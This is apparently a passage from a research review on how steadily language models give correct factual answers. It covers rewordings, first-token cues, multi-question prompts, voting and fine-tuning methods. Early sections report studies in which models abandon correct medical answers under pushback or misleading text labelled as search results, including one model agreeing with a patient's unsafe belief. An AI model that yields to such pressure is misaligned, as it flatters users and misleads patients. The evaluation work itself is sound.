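- additional text that might cast doubt on the correct answer, for example by supporting another option

The table shows the accuracy of three of the five models. MedGemma is a Google model specialised in medicine.

| Follow-up | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
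|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Neutral request (average of five) | 84.6% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| Someone else's wrong answer (average of five) | 48.6% | 89.5% | 69.1% |
| Misleading text, presented as plausible evidence | 29.9% | 49.0% | 37.2% |
| Misleading text, presented as a search result | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 69.6% when it was asked to check its assumptions, although the request contained no medical information and suggested no other answer. The study describes such neutral requests as having little or no effect, which isn't true for this model. The request may have acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Some of Claude's losses under the other follow-ups could therefore come from being questioned at all.

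The timing of a wrong suggestion seems to matter too. When it came with the original question, Claude's average accuracy was still 89.3%. But the two sets of suggestions used different wording, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

All five models lost more accuracy on average from added text than from someone else's opinion. A text that gives reasons is normally better evidence than a bare opinion, though Manczak and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. In the two versions in the table, GPT-4.1 wrote a passage supporting the second most likely option, which is probably the easiest one to persuade a model to choose. Its instructions were to be medically accurate and not to contradict the correct answer. If a passage still added something that changed the patient's case, switching answers could be the right response.

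Calling the passage a search result also lowered Claude's accuracy from 29.9% to 13.5%, even though both versions came from the same generator. The label made almost no difference for GPT-4.1. This matters for systems that look up documents before answering, because a model that relies on anything labelled as retrieved will repeat any errors in it.

A patient may also keep pushing over several messages. *MedPRESS (2026)* scripts conversations in which a patient with an unsafe belief appeals first to personal experience, then to friends and family, and then to articles or videos. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns before agreeing with the patient, a change that a test with a single follow-up would have missed.

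Accuracy can fall during a conversation even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses 2,437 real patient-doctor exchanges from a Reddit forum. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and across five models the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled. Each follow-up was a new question with its own right answer, so the later ones may have been harder. A model was also 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to answer wrongly after an earlier mistake, either because it built on the mistake or because some patients' problems were difficult throughout.

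## Why does a model fail to give a fact it can state elsewhere?

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording but wrongly in another, it does not seem to simply lack the fact. There are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model learned the fact but fails to retrieve it | A small hint, or room to reason, often brings out the right answer |
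| Two answers are almost tied | Failures occur mostly where the model is uncertain, and small changes correct answers as well as spoiling them |
| The model memorised the benchmark's wording | Rewording mostly loses correct answers, and newly written questions don't show the problem |
| The new version is harder or means something slightly different | Many models fail on the same versions, and careful readers can find the change |

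Several of these reasons can apply to the same question. The correct answer may also have been a lucky guess, in which case the model never had the fact.

### Near ties

Suppose a question has two plausible one-token answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49. On another question, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Greedy decoding gives the right answer to both, so a benchmark that asks each question once scores both the same.

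If a rewording lowers the right answer's score by 0.1 relative to the wrong answer's, it multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90.

| | Near tie | Clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Odds of right against wrong | 1.04 | 19 |
| Odds after the shift | 0.94 | 17.2 |
| Probability after the shift | 0.485 | 0.945 |
| Greedy answer after the shift | Wrong | Right |

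A shift of just over 0.04 reverses the near tie, while reversing the clear preference takes about 2.94, more than 70 times as much. In a near tie, the model can also start out slightly favoring a wrong answer, and then the same small shift corrects it. That would explain why GPT-4.1 gained about as many correct answers as it lost when SimpleQA questions were reworded.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, designed a score for how close a correct answer is to being lost. It combines two measurements. One is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

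H = −Σ p_i × log₁₀(p_i)

They compute H over the ten most likely tokens and average it over the tokens of the answer. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when ten tokens share it equally. The other measurement is the breaking temperature, t_b. They raise the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, draw ten answers at each step, and record the first temperature at which fewer than half are correct. The Factual Robustness Score is then:

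f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

Factual Robustness Score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The exponent d sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty, and the figures here use d = 1. In the two-answer example, H is 0.30 for the near tie and 0.09 for the clear preference. If the near-tied answer breaks at a temperature of 0.2, then f = 0.70 × 1.2 − 0.30/1.2 = 0.59, and the score is 1.59/2.59 = 0.61. If the other answer never breaks, its score is 1 by rule.

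For each model, the test used only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature zero, 1,000 from each of three question sets. Average scores were 0.761 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.812 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.855 for Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.923 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.935 for Qwen-2.5-14B. An answer that breaks at 2.0 scores at most 0.80, and one that never breaks scores 1, so at least two thirds of Qwen-2.5-14B's answers never broke. Much of the difference between models probably comes from how many of their answers never broke.

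Uncertain answers tended to break at lower temperatures, but the correlation between entropy and breaking temperature was only about −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Numbers and places were the most stable answers, and people's names were the least stable. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names are less stable because they take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

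These results show that some correct answers are much easier to lose than others. But the researchers changed only the temperature, so they didn't test whether rewording the question overturns the same fragile answers. Random-text experiments by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang offer some support for the idea that it does. When they added pseudo-words, answers changed somewhat more on questions that a model already answered inconsistently.

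Yu and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-3B to see where its preference changes. Using a version of the logit lens, they computed the following at each layer for the original question and for a rewording that caused an error:

Preference = log P(first token of the right answer) − log P(first token of the wrong answer)

In natural logarithms, this is 0.04 for the near tie above and 2.94 for the clear preference. In the illustrated case, the model increasingly favoured the right answer in its later layers when given the original question, but shifted towards the wrong one when given the reworded question. The last layer must favour the wrong token if the model goes on to write it, so the case adds only that the model's preferences under the two wordings diverged late. One case can't show whether this is typical.

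They also found that the embedding of a question joined to its answer moved further when a rewording caused an error. This is weak evidence of a change inside the model, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, which would move the embedding anyway.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

In October 2026, Sok and colleagues published a test for language models called first-token cueing. They place the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding. If the question is who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, the reply might begin with "Charles", and the model has to complete the name. The test is similar to giving people the first sound of a name that is on the tip of their tongue, which often lets them say it.

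Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the cue raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 points and token F1 by 13.0 to 33.7 points, depending on the model. These gains are averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, a set of real questions from Google's search suggestions.

These gains are somewhat inflated. About a tenth of the questions have a one-token answer, so the cue is the whole answer. Token F1 can also give credit for a supplied first word when the rest of the answer is wrong. For their main results, the researchers therefore used only answers of at least two tokens and had a judge model grade them. Some of those results, pooled over the three sets, were:

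| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.8% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them, between 40% and 50% in 13 of the 16 models.

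Most of these errors seem to arise at the start of the answer. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1 8B's entropy was highest at the first token, and that token's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. When the researchers supplied the answer one token at a time, the first token corrected more of this model's errors than all the later tokens combined.

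Near ties can explain only some of the errors. On average across the models, the right first token ranked second to fifth in 22% of errors, and the cue corrected about two thirds of these. In 41% of errors, it ranked below fiftieth, and the cue still corrected roughly a third. But a low rank doesn't always mean that the model was far from answering correctly, because a correct answer can begin in more than one way.

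### Does the cue give the answer away?

Someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. In the English tests, the first token given as a cue averaged three to four characters, which is a bigger hint than one letter. Every model gained most when the token had four or more characters, though exact match still rose by 6 to 21 points with a single character. The cue also helped less in Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter. The cue's information therefore clearly accounts for part of the gain.

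Sok and colleagues ran several controls:

- A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 22.7 points.
- A wrong but plausible first token also lowered it. On TriviaQA questions where Llama-3.1 8B had such an alternative, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 51.7%, while the right token raised it to 86.1%.
- The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the same model's accuracy by less than one point on each question set.

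These controls show that the cue has to be correct, but not that the model had already learned the fact. A model that was guessing would also do better with a true cue and worse with a false one.

A fourth, more informative control crosses the cues of two questions. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. They chose pairs where the model had assigned the two starts about equal probability. For the 1900 Olympics, this would compare "P" for Paris with "L" for London. If the cue worked only as a hint, the model should continue both with similar confidence.

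The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently on 60.0% to 66.7% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model always recognised the correct start on some questions and was at chance on the rest, it would need to recognise about a fifth of the correct starts to score 60% and about a third to score 66.7%. A slight preference across many questions could produce the same figures. The test used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, so recognition may be more common on other questions.

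Partial knowledge could also produce the preference. For example, a model might know only that the city was French. When the researchers matched answers more narrowly, such as cities with cities, Llama-3.1 8B favoured the correct cues in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 72.2% under the broader matching, so broad answer types explain little of the effect.

Reasoning provides evidence that doesn't depend on a cue. The researchers let the models reason step by step 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Llama-3.1 8B solved 77% of the questions it had missed at first but got right with the cue, compared with 59% of all the questions it had missed. For Llama-3.1 70B, the figures were 62% and 47%. One would expect this overlap if both methods recover learned facts. But both a cue and 16 attempts would also help a model get answers that are easy to guess.

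A model's confidence is a poor guide to which first character will lead to a correct answer. When Llama-3.1 8B was made to begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits in turn, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for 64.2% of questions. Picking the answer with the highest total probability got 52.2% right by exact match, barely above the 50.0% for greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued the correct one more confidently than its own on only 39.9% of questions.

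The cue therefore probably corrects some errors by helping the model retrieve a fact it already knows, and others by giving a hint strong enough for a good guess. The controls don't determine how many errors are of each kind.

### The same question alone and among four others

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact when the question stays much the same but is asked alongside others. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* introduced a test called SLAQ, in which models are asked five questions about a topic, first separately and then together. It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. The paper tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding.

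Most models answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly in each format, and all but the two smallest did better when the questions came one at a time than in the long answer. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of the facts were usually right in one format and wrong in the other. The difference in overall accuracy between formats must be smaller, because the models got some facts right only in the long answer.

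SLAQ counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. For example, "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" count as agreement because both are wrong about a war that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. Every model got at least slightly more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. For a model with 75% agreement and the lowest reported balance, about 63% of facts would be wrong both times and 12% right both times.

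Grading errors probably inflate the disagreement between short and long answers. The judge model matched a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes on short and long answers were independent, about 12% of the pairs would appear to disagree even if the tested model had been right both times or wrong both times on every fact. The judge's mistakes on the same fact are probably related, which would reduce this figure.

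Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The paper attributes this to the increasing difficulty of answering several questions at once. But the later questions may have been harder, since a language model wrote all five from an article and may have started with the most prominent facts. Asking the first and fifth questions individually and comparing their accuracy would help distinguish between these explanations.

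Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next was right fell from 45% to 24%. After four correct answers, it was 57%, against a baseline of 30%. The paper describes this as momentum, in which success or failure reinforces itself, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on familiar topics and 10% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly familiar, so the next answer has about a 70% chance of being right. After three wrong answers, the chance is about 12%. This invented example produces a stronger pattern than SLAQ found.

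The researchers then examined which parts of the model contribute to each answer. They switched off one component at a time, either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A component's importance is the share of the answer token's score that disappears:

Importance = (score with the component − score without it) / score with the component

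They collected components in order of importance until these recovered at least 90% of the score, then compared the sets for the short and long answers. They did this for 240 facts in four small Qwen models. The models answered correctly in both formats for half of the facts and in only one format for the other half. The shared components made up 31.6% of the combined set when both answers were right and 27.2% when one was wrong.

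A simple classifier used six such measures of similarity to predict whether the model had given a fact correctly in both formats. Its accuracy was up to 78% according to the paper's abstract and 76% according to its results section, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was how similar the attention heads' order of importance was in the two answers.

This fits the idea that the model retrieves the same fact by different routes, one of which fails. It doesn't establish that the different route caused the error, because right and wrong answers contain different words, and the model may use different components to produce different words.

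### Memorised wording and harder versions

Memorisation of benchmark questions could account for some of the drop on older benchmarks, where models lose more correct answers than they gain when questions are reworded. It can't explain the SLAQ results, because those questions were newly written for the test, or the first-token results, because the wording of the question was the same with and without the cue.

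A direct test would compare models trained before a benchmark was published with models trained afterwards. Several people could write new wordings for each question without basing them on the original. If only the later models answered the original wording more accurately than the new ones, memorisation would be the likely cause. If both groups did so by the same margin, the original was probably just clearer.

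A harder or altered question should lead many models to make errors. That fits the reworded maths questions, where the strongest models all lost similar amounts of accuracy, but not the random-text tests, where results changed on different questions for different models. The best explanation can therefore differ between kinds of test, and researchers should read the question versions that several models fail before counting them as failures of memory.

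### When does one correct answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer among several wordings as a sign of stored knowledge, but the model may simply have guessed. If it guesses correctly with probability g each time, and the guesses are independent, then:

P(at least one correct answer in k wordings) = 1 − (1 − g)^k

| Chance of a correct guess | At least one correct in nine wordings |
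|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 3% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Given eight rewordings of each SimpleQA question it had first missed, GPT-4.1 answered 20.4% of the questions correctly at least once. A 2.8% chance of guessing correctly on each rewording would produce that figure even if the model had stored none of the answers. A model that could narrow a date to a period of about 35 years would have roughly that chance of guessing the year.

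Luck probably doesn't explain the whole 20.4%, because many SimpleQA answers are much harder to guess. Under greedy decoding, similar wordings also tend to produce the same guess, so eight rewordings are less likely to include a lucky guess than eight independent attempts.

Researchers could check whether the model guessed a correct answer by asking the same question in new wordings. If it had guessed, the right answer should appear no more often than the most common wrong answers. If the model gives the right answer to four of ten new wordings and no wrong answer more than once, it has almost certainly learned something about the fact, even though it would still fail to give most users the right answer.

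A model can also have learned a fact without ever stating it in a test. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), cited by Sok and colleagues, measured knowledge by how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. In some cases, the model ranked the correct answer first but didn't produce it even after extensive sampling. By that standard, any-wording accuracy would miss some of what a model knows, though lucky guesses also inflate it.

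## Can prompting or training make correct answers steadier?

Having a model reason before it answers and fine-tuning it on reworded questions have both raised strict accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. The evidence for other methods is weaker because it mostly shows fewer refusals or more agreement between answers. A model can improve on both without raising its strict accuracy.

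### Rewording the question before answering

Faghih and colleagues tested a method they call self-paraphrasing. In a single prompt, they asked the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one final answer. Splitting the task into two prompts made no meaningful difference.

The table shows results on part of SimpleQA for six of the seven models. The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer.

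| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

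Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that the method recovers knowledge. But most of these models simply refused less often. GPT-3.5 declined 51.3% of the questions at first and 19.4% with self-paraphrasing. Its share of correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its share of wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its extra answers was right.

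GPT-4o instead answered fewer questions. It gave fewer correct answers, but a larger share of its answers were correct. The strongest evidence for the method comes from GPT-4.1, whose correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers hardly changed, but a gain that small could be chance.

None of these figures measures strict accuracy, because the test used only one starting wording per question. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. To find out, researchers would have to apply the method to each rewording separately and count the questions the model gets right every time.

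### Voting over several wordings

A developer can also have the model answer several rewordings of a question separately and keep the most common answer. This barely changed GPT-4.1's total accuracy on SimpleQA, but it could still make answers steadier.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly in every wording, 15 in 75% of wordings, 15 in 25% of wordings, and 10 in none. Four users ask each question in their own words, and each time the system either answers directly or takes a vote over its answers to nine new rewordings.

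| Measure over the four users | Direct answer | Vote over nine rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Strict accuracy | 65% | 72% |
| Any-wording accuracy | 85% | 78% |

The vote is right about 95% of the time on questions the model usually gets right, and about 5% of the time on questions it usually gets wrong. Strict accuracy therefore rises and any-wording accuracy falls, while the average stays the same. The example assumes the nine rewordings don't depend on how the user asked. Real rewordings would probably keep some of the user's phrasing, which would reduce the benefit.

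### Do larger models and reasoning raise strict accuracy?

Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen-3 models, varying size and reasoning separately. The table below shows the results for TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct in every wording, calculated as strict accuracy divided by original accuracy.

| Parameters | Strict accuracy, no reasoning | Strict accuracy, reasoning | Stayed correct, no reasoning | Stayed correct, reasoning |
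|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.5% | 8.9% | 42% | 42% |
| 1.7 billion | 7.0% | 34.1% | 41% | 64% |
| 4 billion | 16.9% | 48.3% | 47% | 72% |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | 61.5% | 67% | 84% |
| 14 billion | 41.2% | 64.8% | 66% | 85% |
| 32 billion | 44.1% | 69.8% | 68% | 85% |

Above 8 billion parameters, larger models answered more questions correctly, but their correct answers were no steadier. Without reasoning, about a third of those answers failed in at least one wording, whether the model had 8 or 32 billion parameters. Reasoning roughly halved that share.

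The judges labelled fewer questions when the models reasoned, but that doesn't explain the whole gain, because the number of questions answered correctly in every wording also rose for all models except the smallest. For the largest model, it rose from about 171 to 192.

Reasoning gave no such benefit on SimpleQA. Without reasoning, the largest model answered about 16 of 1,024 questions correctly in every wording, compared with about 7 of 840 with reasoning.

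### Training a model to compare wordings

*RoParQ* fine-tunes a model to check its answer against a second wording of the question. Each training example contains an exam question and a paraphrase of it. Under the instructions, the model must restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and check that it would choose the same option for both. Training uses LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

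Three small models went through this training. The test used three versions of each question, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and shuffled the answer options. The measure, XParaCon, starts with the model's accuracy on each version of a question and takes the standard deviation of the three figures:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation over all questions)

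A higher score means steadier accuracy, and each extra point means the average spread is half as large. The last column converts the scores back into that spread.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | XParaCon | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
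| Qwen-3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and less sensitive to wording, so their strict accuracy probably rose too. On maths, Llama became steadier but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less steady.

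Like other measures of consistency, XParaCon gives a good score to a model that is consistently wrong. Before training, Mistral answered only about a third of the maths questions correctly but scored better on XParaCon than Llama, which answered nearly three quarters correctly.

Llama's improvement is probably exaggerated, because the same Llama model was used as the judge that selected the benchmark's questions. On questions chosen for their instability, almost any change to the model would tend to make it look steadier. Mistral and Qwen were not used to select the questions, and their spread on general knowledge fell much less.

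*RoParQ* describes the trained models as comparable to much larger ones. On general knowledge, training closed a quarter to a half of the gap in spread between each small model and a larger one from the same family. Some of that gain may come from writing out a paraphrase before answering rather than from the training. Giving the untrained models the same instructions would help separate the two effects.

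### Training towards the majority answer

Both kinds of fine-tuning on reworded questions covered here need correct answers to train on, except when the model supplies its own. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models without any correct answers. Their method asks a model the same thing through 4 to 15 prompt templates and treats the majority answer as if it were correct. If no answer wins more than half of the templates, the method skips that example. Otherwise, training tries to reduce up to three losses:

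- **Majority loss** is the average of −log P(majority answer) over all templates. Reducing it makes the majority answer more likely whichever template the user chooses.
- **Agreement loss** measures how much the model's probabilities differ among the templates that most confidently gave the majority answer.
- **Alignment loss** measures how far the probabilities for the remaining templates are from the average of that confident group. It carries more weight when the confidence gap between the two groups is larger.

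When every template already gives the same answer confidently, there is no second group to align, so only the first two losses apply.

Hejabi and colleagues tested two 3-billion-parameter models on 11 classification tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same label. Their F1 score measures how well the model assigns labels, not how many words two answers share.

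On average, Qwen2.5-3B gained 11.6 points in agreement and 8.9 in F1, and Llama-3.2-3B gained 14.2 and 8.0. The majority loss alone gave Qwen nearly the same gains (11.7 and 8.4), so the other two losses added little. An older method, swarm distillation, pulls all templates towards their common average whether or not they gave the majority answer. It slightly lowered Qwen's average agreement.

The results don't include strict accuracy, but it can be estimated for StoryCloze, the story-ending test. Training raised Qwen's F1 on this task from 85.4 to 96.3 and its agreement from 85.2% to 97.3%. Each example has five templates, so even one different answer makes 40% of the example's answer pairs disagree. After training, therefore, at most about 7% of examples (2.7/40) can have had mixed answers.

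If F1 is close to accuracy on this two-way choice, strict accuracy rose from at most about 85% before training to at least about 90% afterwards. That is a gain in reliability, but choosing a story ending is quite different from recalling a fact.

#### Can a wrong majority become firmer?

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in six of ten templates and the right one in the other four. If training works as intended, the model will give the wrong answer in all ten. Agreement on this question will rise from 47% to 100%, and accuracy will fall from 40% to zero.

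Perfect training towards the majority answer can raise strict accuracy but not lower it. If most of the model's answers to a question were correct, the training makes the rest correct too. It destroys correct answers only on questions that the model was already failing in some wording, and strict accuracy on those was already zero. Researchers therefore also need average accuracy to see how many correct answers the method has destroyed.

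This seems to have happened on WiC, a task in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Llama's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, and its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Qwen's majority labels had an F1 of only 1.2 before training, probably because the majority label was almost always "different meaning". Training towards those labels could hardly teach Qwen to recognise matching meanings, even though many of the labels may have been correct.

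The risk could be greater for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, most of GPT-4.1's responses were false for 49.2% of questions and correct for 38.4%. The method would skip a question if the false answers to it differed from one another, but training would reinforce a mistake that the model repeats.

Hejabi and colleagues also found gains with templates the models hadn't seen in training, and usually when they trained a model on one task and tested it on another. In the cross-task test, they didn't train on the three tasks with the weakest results. They haven't tested the method on open-ended questions, where a program would first have to decide which answers count as the same.

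### Training on confusing rewordings

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can raise strict accuracy. They reworded SimpleQuestions items with their rewriter, which they had trained to make models fail, and kept the rewordings that passed the equivalence check. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the reference answer to each rewording. They didn't select rewordings that had caused errors, so the training data probably included many that the model could already answer correctly.

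For the test, four models each wrote eight rewordings per question. One was the rewriter that had produced the training data, and the others were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and the original Qwen3-8B. Strict accuracy here means correctly answering every rewording that passed the equivalence check.

| Test rewriter | SimpleQuestions: strict | SimpleQuestions: any wording | PopQA: strict | PopQA: any wording |
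|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

Strict accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, including those with other rewriters and a question set that the training didn't use. The three other rewriters seem to have followed the same instructions to use confusing language, so these comparisons don't quite test ordinary phrasing. Qwen3-8B's rewordings are the closest to it because they tend to stay near the original question, and strict accuracy rose clearly on those too.

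Any-wording accuracy fell every time, as in the voting example. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became more consistent about facts it could already state, rather than learning new ones. That fits the figures, but average accuracy also rose, by about 3 to 5 points on SimpleQuestions and 1 to 3 on PopQA. The model may have learned which kinds of answer these datasets expect and how to phrase them. It may also have stopped varying its guesses, which would lower any-wording accuracy even if it lost no real knowledge.

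The study has no control model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the confusing rewordings and how much from practice with short factual questions. A second control, fine-tuned on ordinary rewordings, would show whether a specially trained rewriter helps enough to justify training it.

### Several queries per question, or one round of training?

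Voting over nine wordings takes nine answers per question, plus the work of writing the rewordings and matching the answers. Self-paraphrasing and reasoning each take only one query but a longer reply. All three methods make every question slower and more expensive to answer, but they work even with models that a developer can reach only through a company's website or programming interface.

Training takes more computing time at the start. Hejabi and colleagues report 3 to 23 hours per dataset, on one large graphics processor or seven smaller ones. Yu and colleagues trained each rewriter for about 28 hours on eight processors, or 224 processor-hours, before fine-tuning the answering model.

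Suppose one answer takes one second of processor time. A vote over nine wordings then adds at least eight seconds per question, so 224 processor-hours would cover the extra time for about 100,000 such votes (224 × 3,600 / 8). A busy service could pass that number quickly, and training would then use less processor time than voting if it worked equally well. A trained model can still need more time per question than a single short answer takes, since some methods make answers longer. The *RoParQ* method, for example, has the model write a paraphrase first.

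## Does high accuracy already guarantee steady answers in use?

High accuracy limits how much a model's answers can vary, but the limit is strict only when accuracy is very close to 100%. A model that is right 96% of the time can still answer a tenth of the questions differently depending on the wording. Benchmark accuracy can also differ from accuracy in use, where people phrase questions loosely, include mistaken details, or ask about documents the model has never seen.

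### The case that accuracy is enough

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model has mastered a task, its answers become steady without special effort. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA.

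Each model answered every example in 24 setups, which combined two prompt templates, two or four worked examples in the prompt, three levels of noise (such as random characters around the prompt), and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. An example counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across the 54 pairs of model and dataset. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 setups for 81% to 94% of the reviews. That is far more than independent errors would produce, since a model with a 96% chance of being right in each setup would be right in all 24 for only about 38% of the reviews (0.96^24).

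Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy and robustness correlated at 0.91. They conclude that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

It is plausible that high accuracy already guarantees steady answers. If a model gives the right answer a much higher probability than any other, a small change in the prompt shouldn't change its answer. GPT-4.1's correct answers also stayed correct more often when questions were reworded on TruthfulQA, where it was more accurate, than on SimpleQA.

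### How much of the link is arithmetic?

Correct answers to the same question agree with each other, so some of the correlation between accuracy and steadiness would appear with any models. If a model's answers to a question differ between setups, at least one of them must be wrong. With 24 setups and accuracy a, a question gets 24(1 − a) wrong answers on average, so the share of unsteady questions can't exceed 24(1 − a).

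| Accuracy | Lowest possible share of steady questions | Share if every setup were an independent try |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 96% | 4% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy has to be steady, but below about 96% accuracy guarantees nothing.

The independence baseline in the last column is also very easy to beat because it assumes that every question is equally hard. Any spread in difficulty raises the share of steady questions above the baseline, and every real dataset has some spread. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and answers the other 10 correctly in 60% of setups. Its accuracy is 96%, and about 90% of the questions are steady, far above the baseline of 38%, even though the model fails 40% of the time on the other 10.

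The 92.4% figure also depends heavily on differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, so a straight line through all the results mostly shows that hard datasets have low accuracy and low robustness. It is much less informative about two models with similar accuracy on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were steady and only 56% of the smaller one's.

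A model with low accuracy can also give steady answers. On FinQA, one of the ToRR datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had 4% accuracy but the highest robustness score (0.63) of 14 models. ToRR measures how much the score on each example varies between setups, so an example that a model always gets wrong counts as robust.

Even on IMDB, 6% to 19% of the reviews got different answers in different setups. A model with 19 unsteady reviews out of 100 gave between 72 and 120 wrong answers in total (3% to 5% of 2,400). That averages at most about four to six wrong answers out of 24 for each unsteady review, so someone who submits one will usually get the right label. Some of the variation probably also comes from sampling, since both temperatures were above zero.

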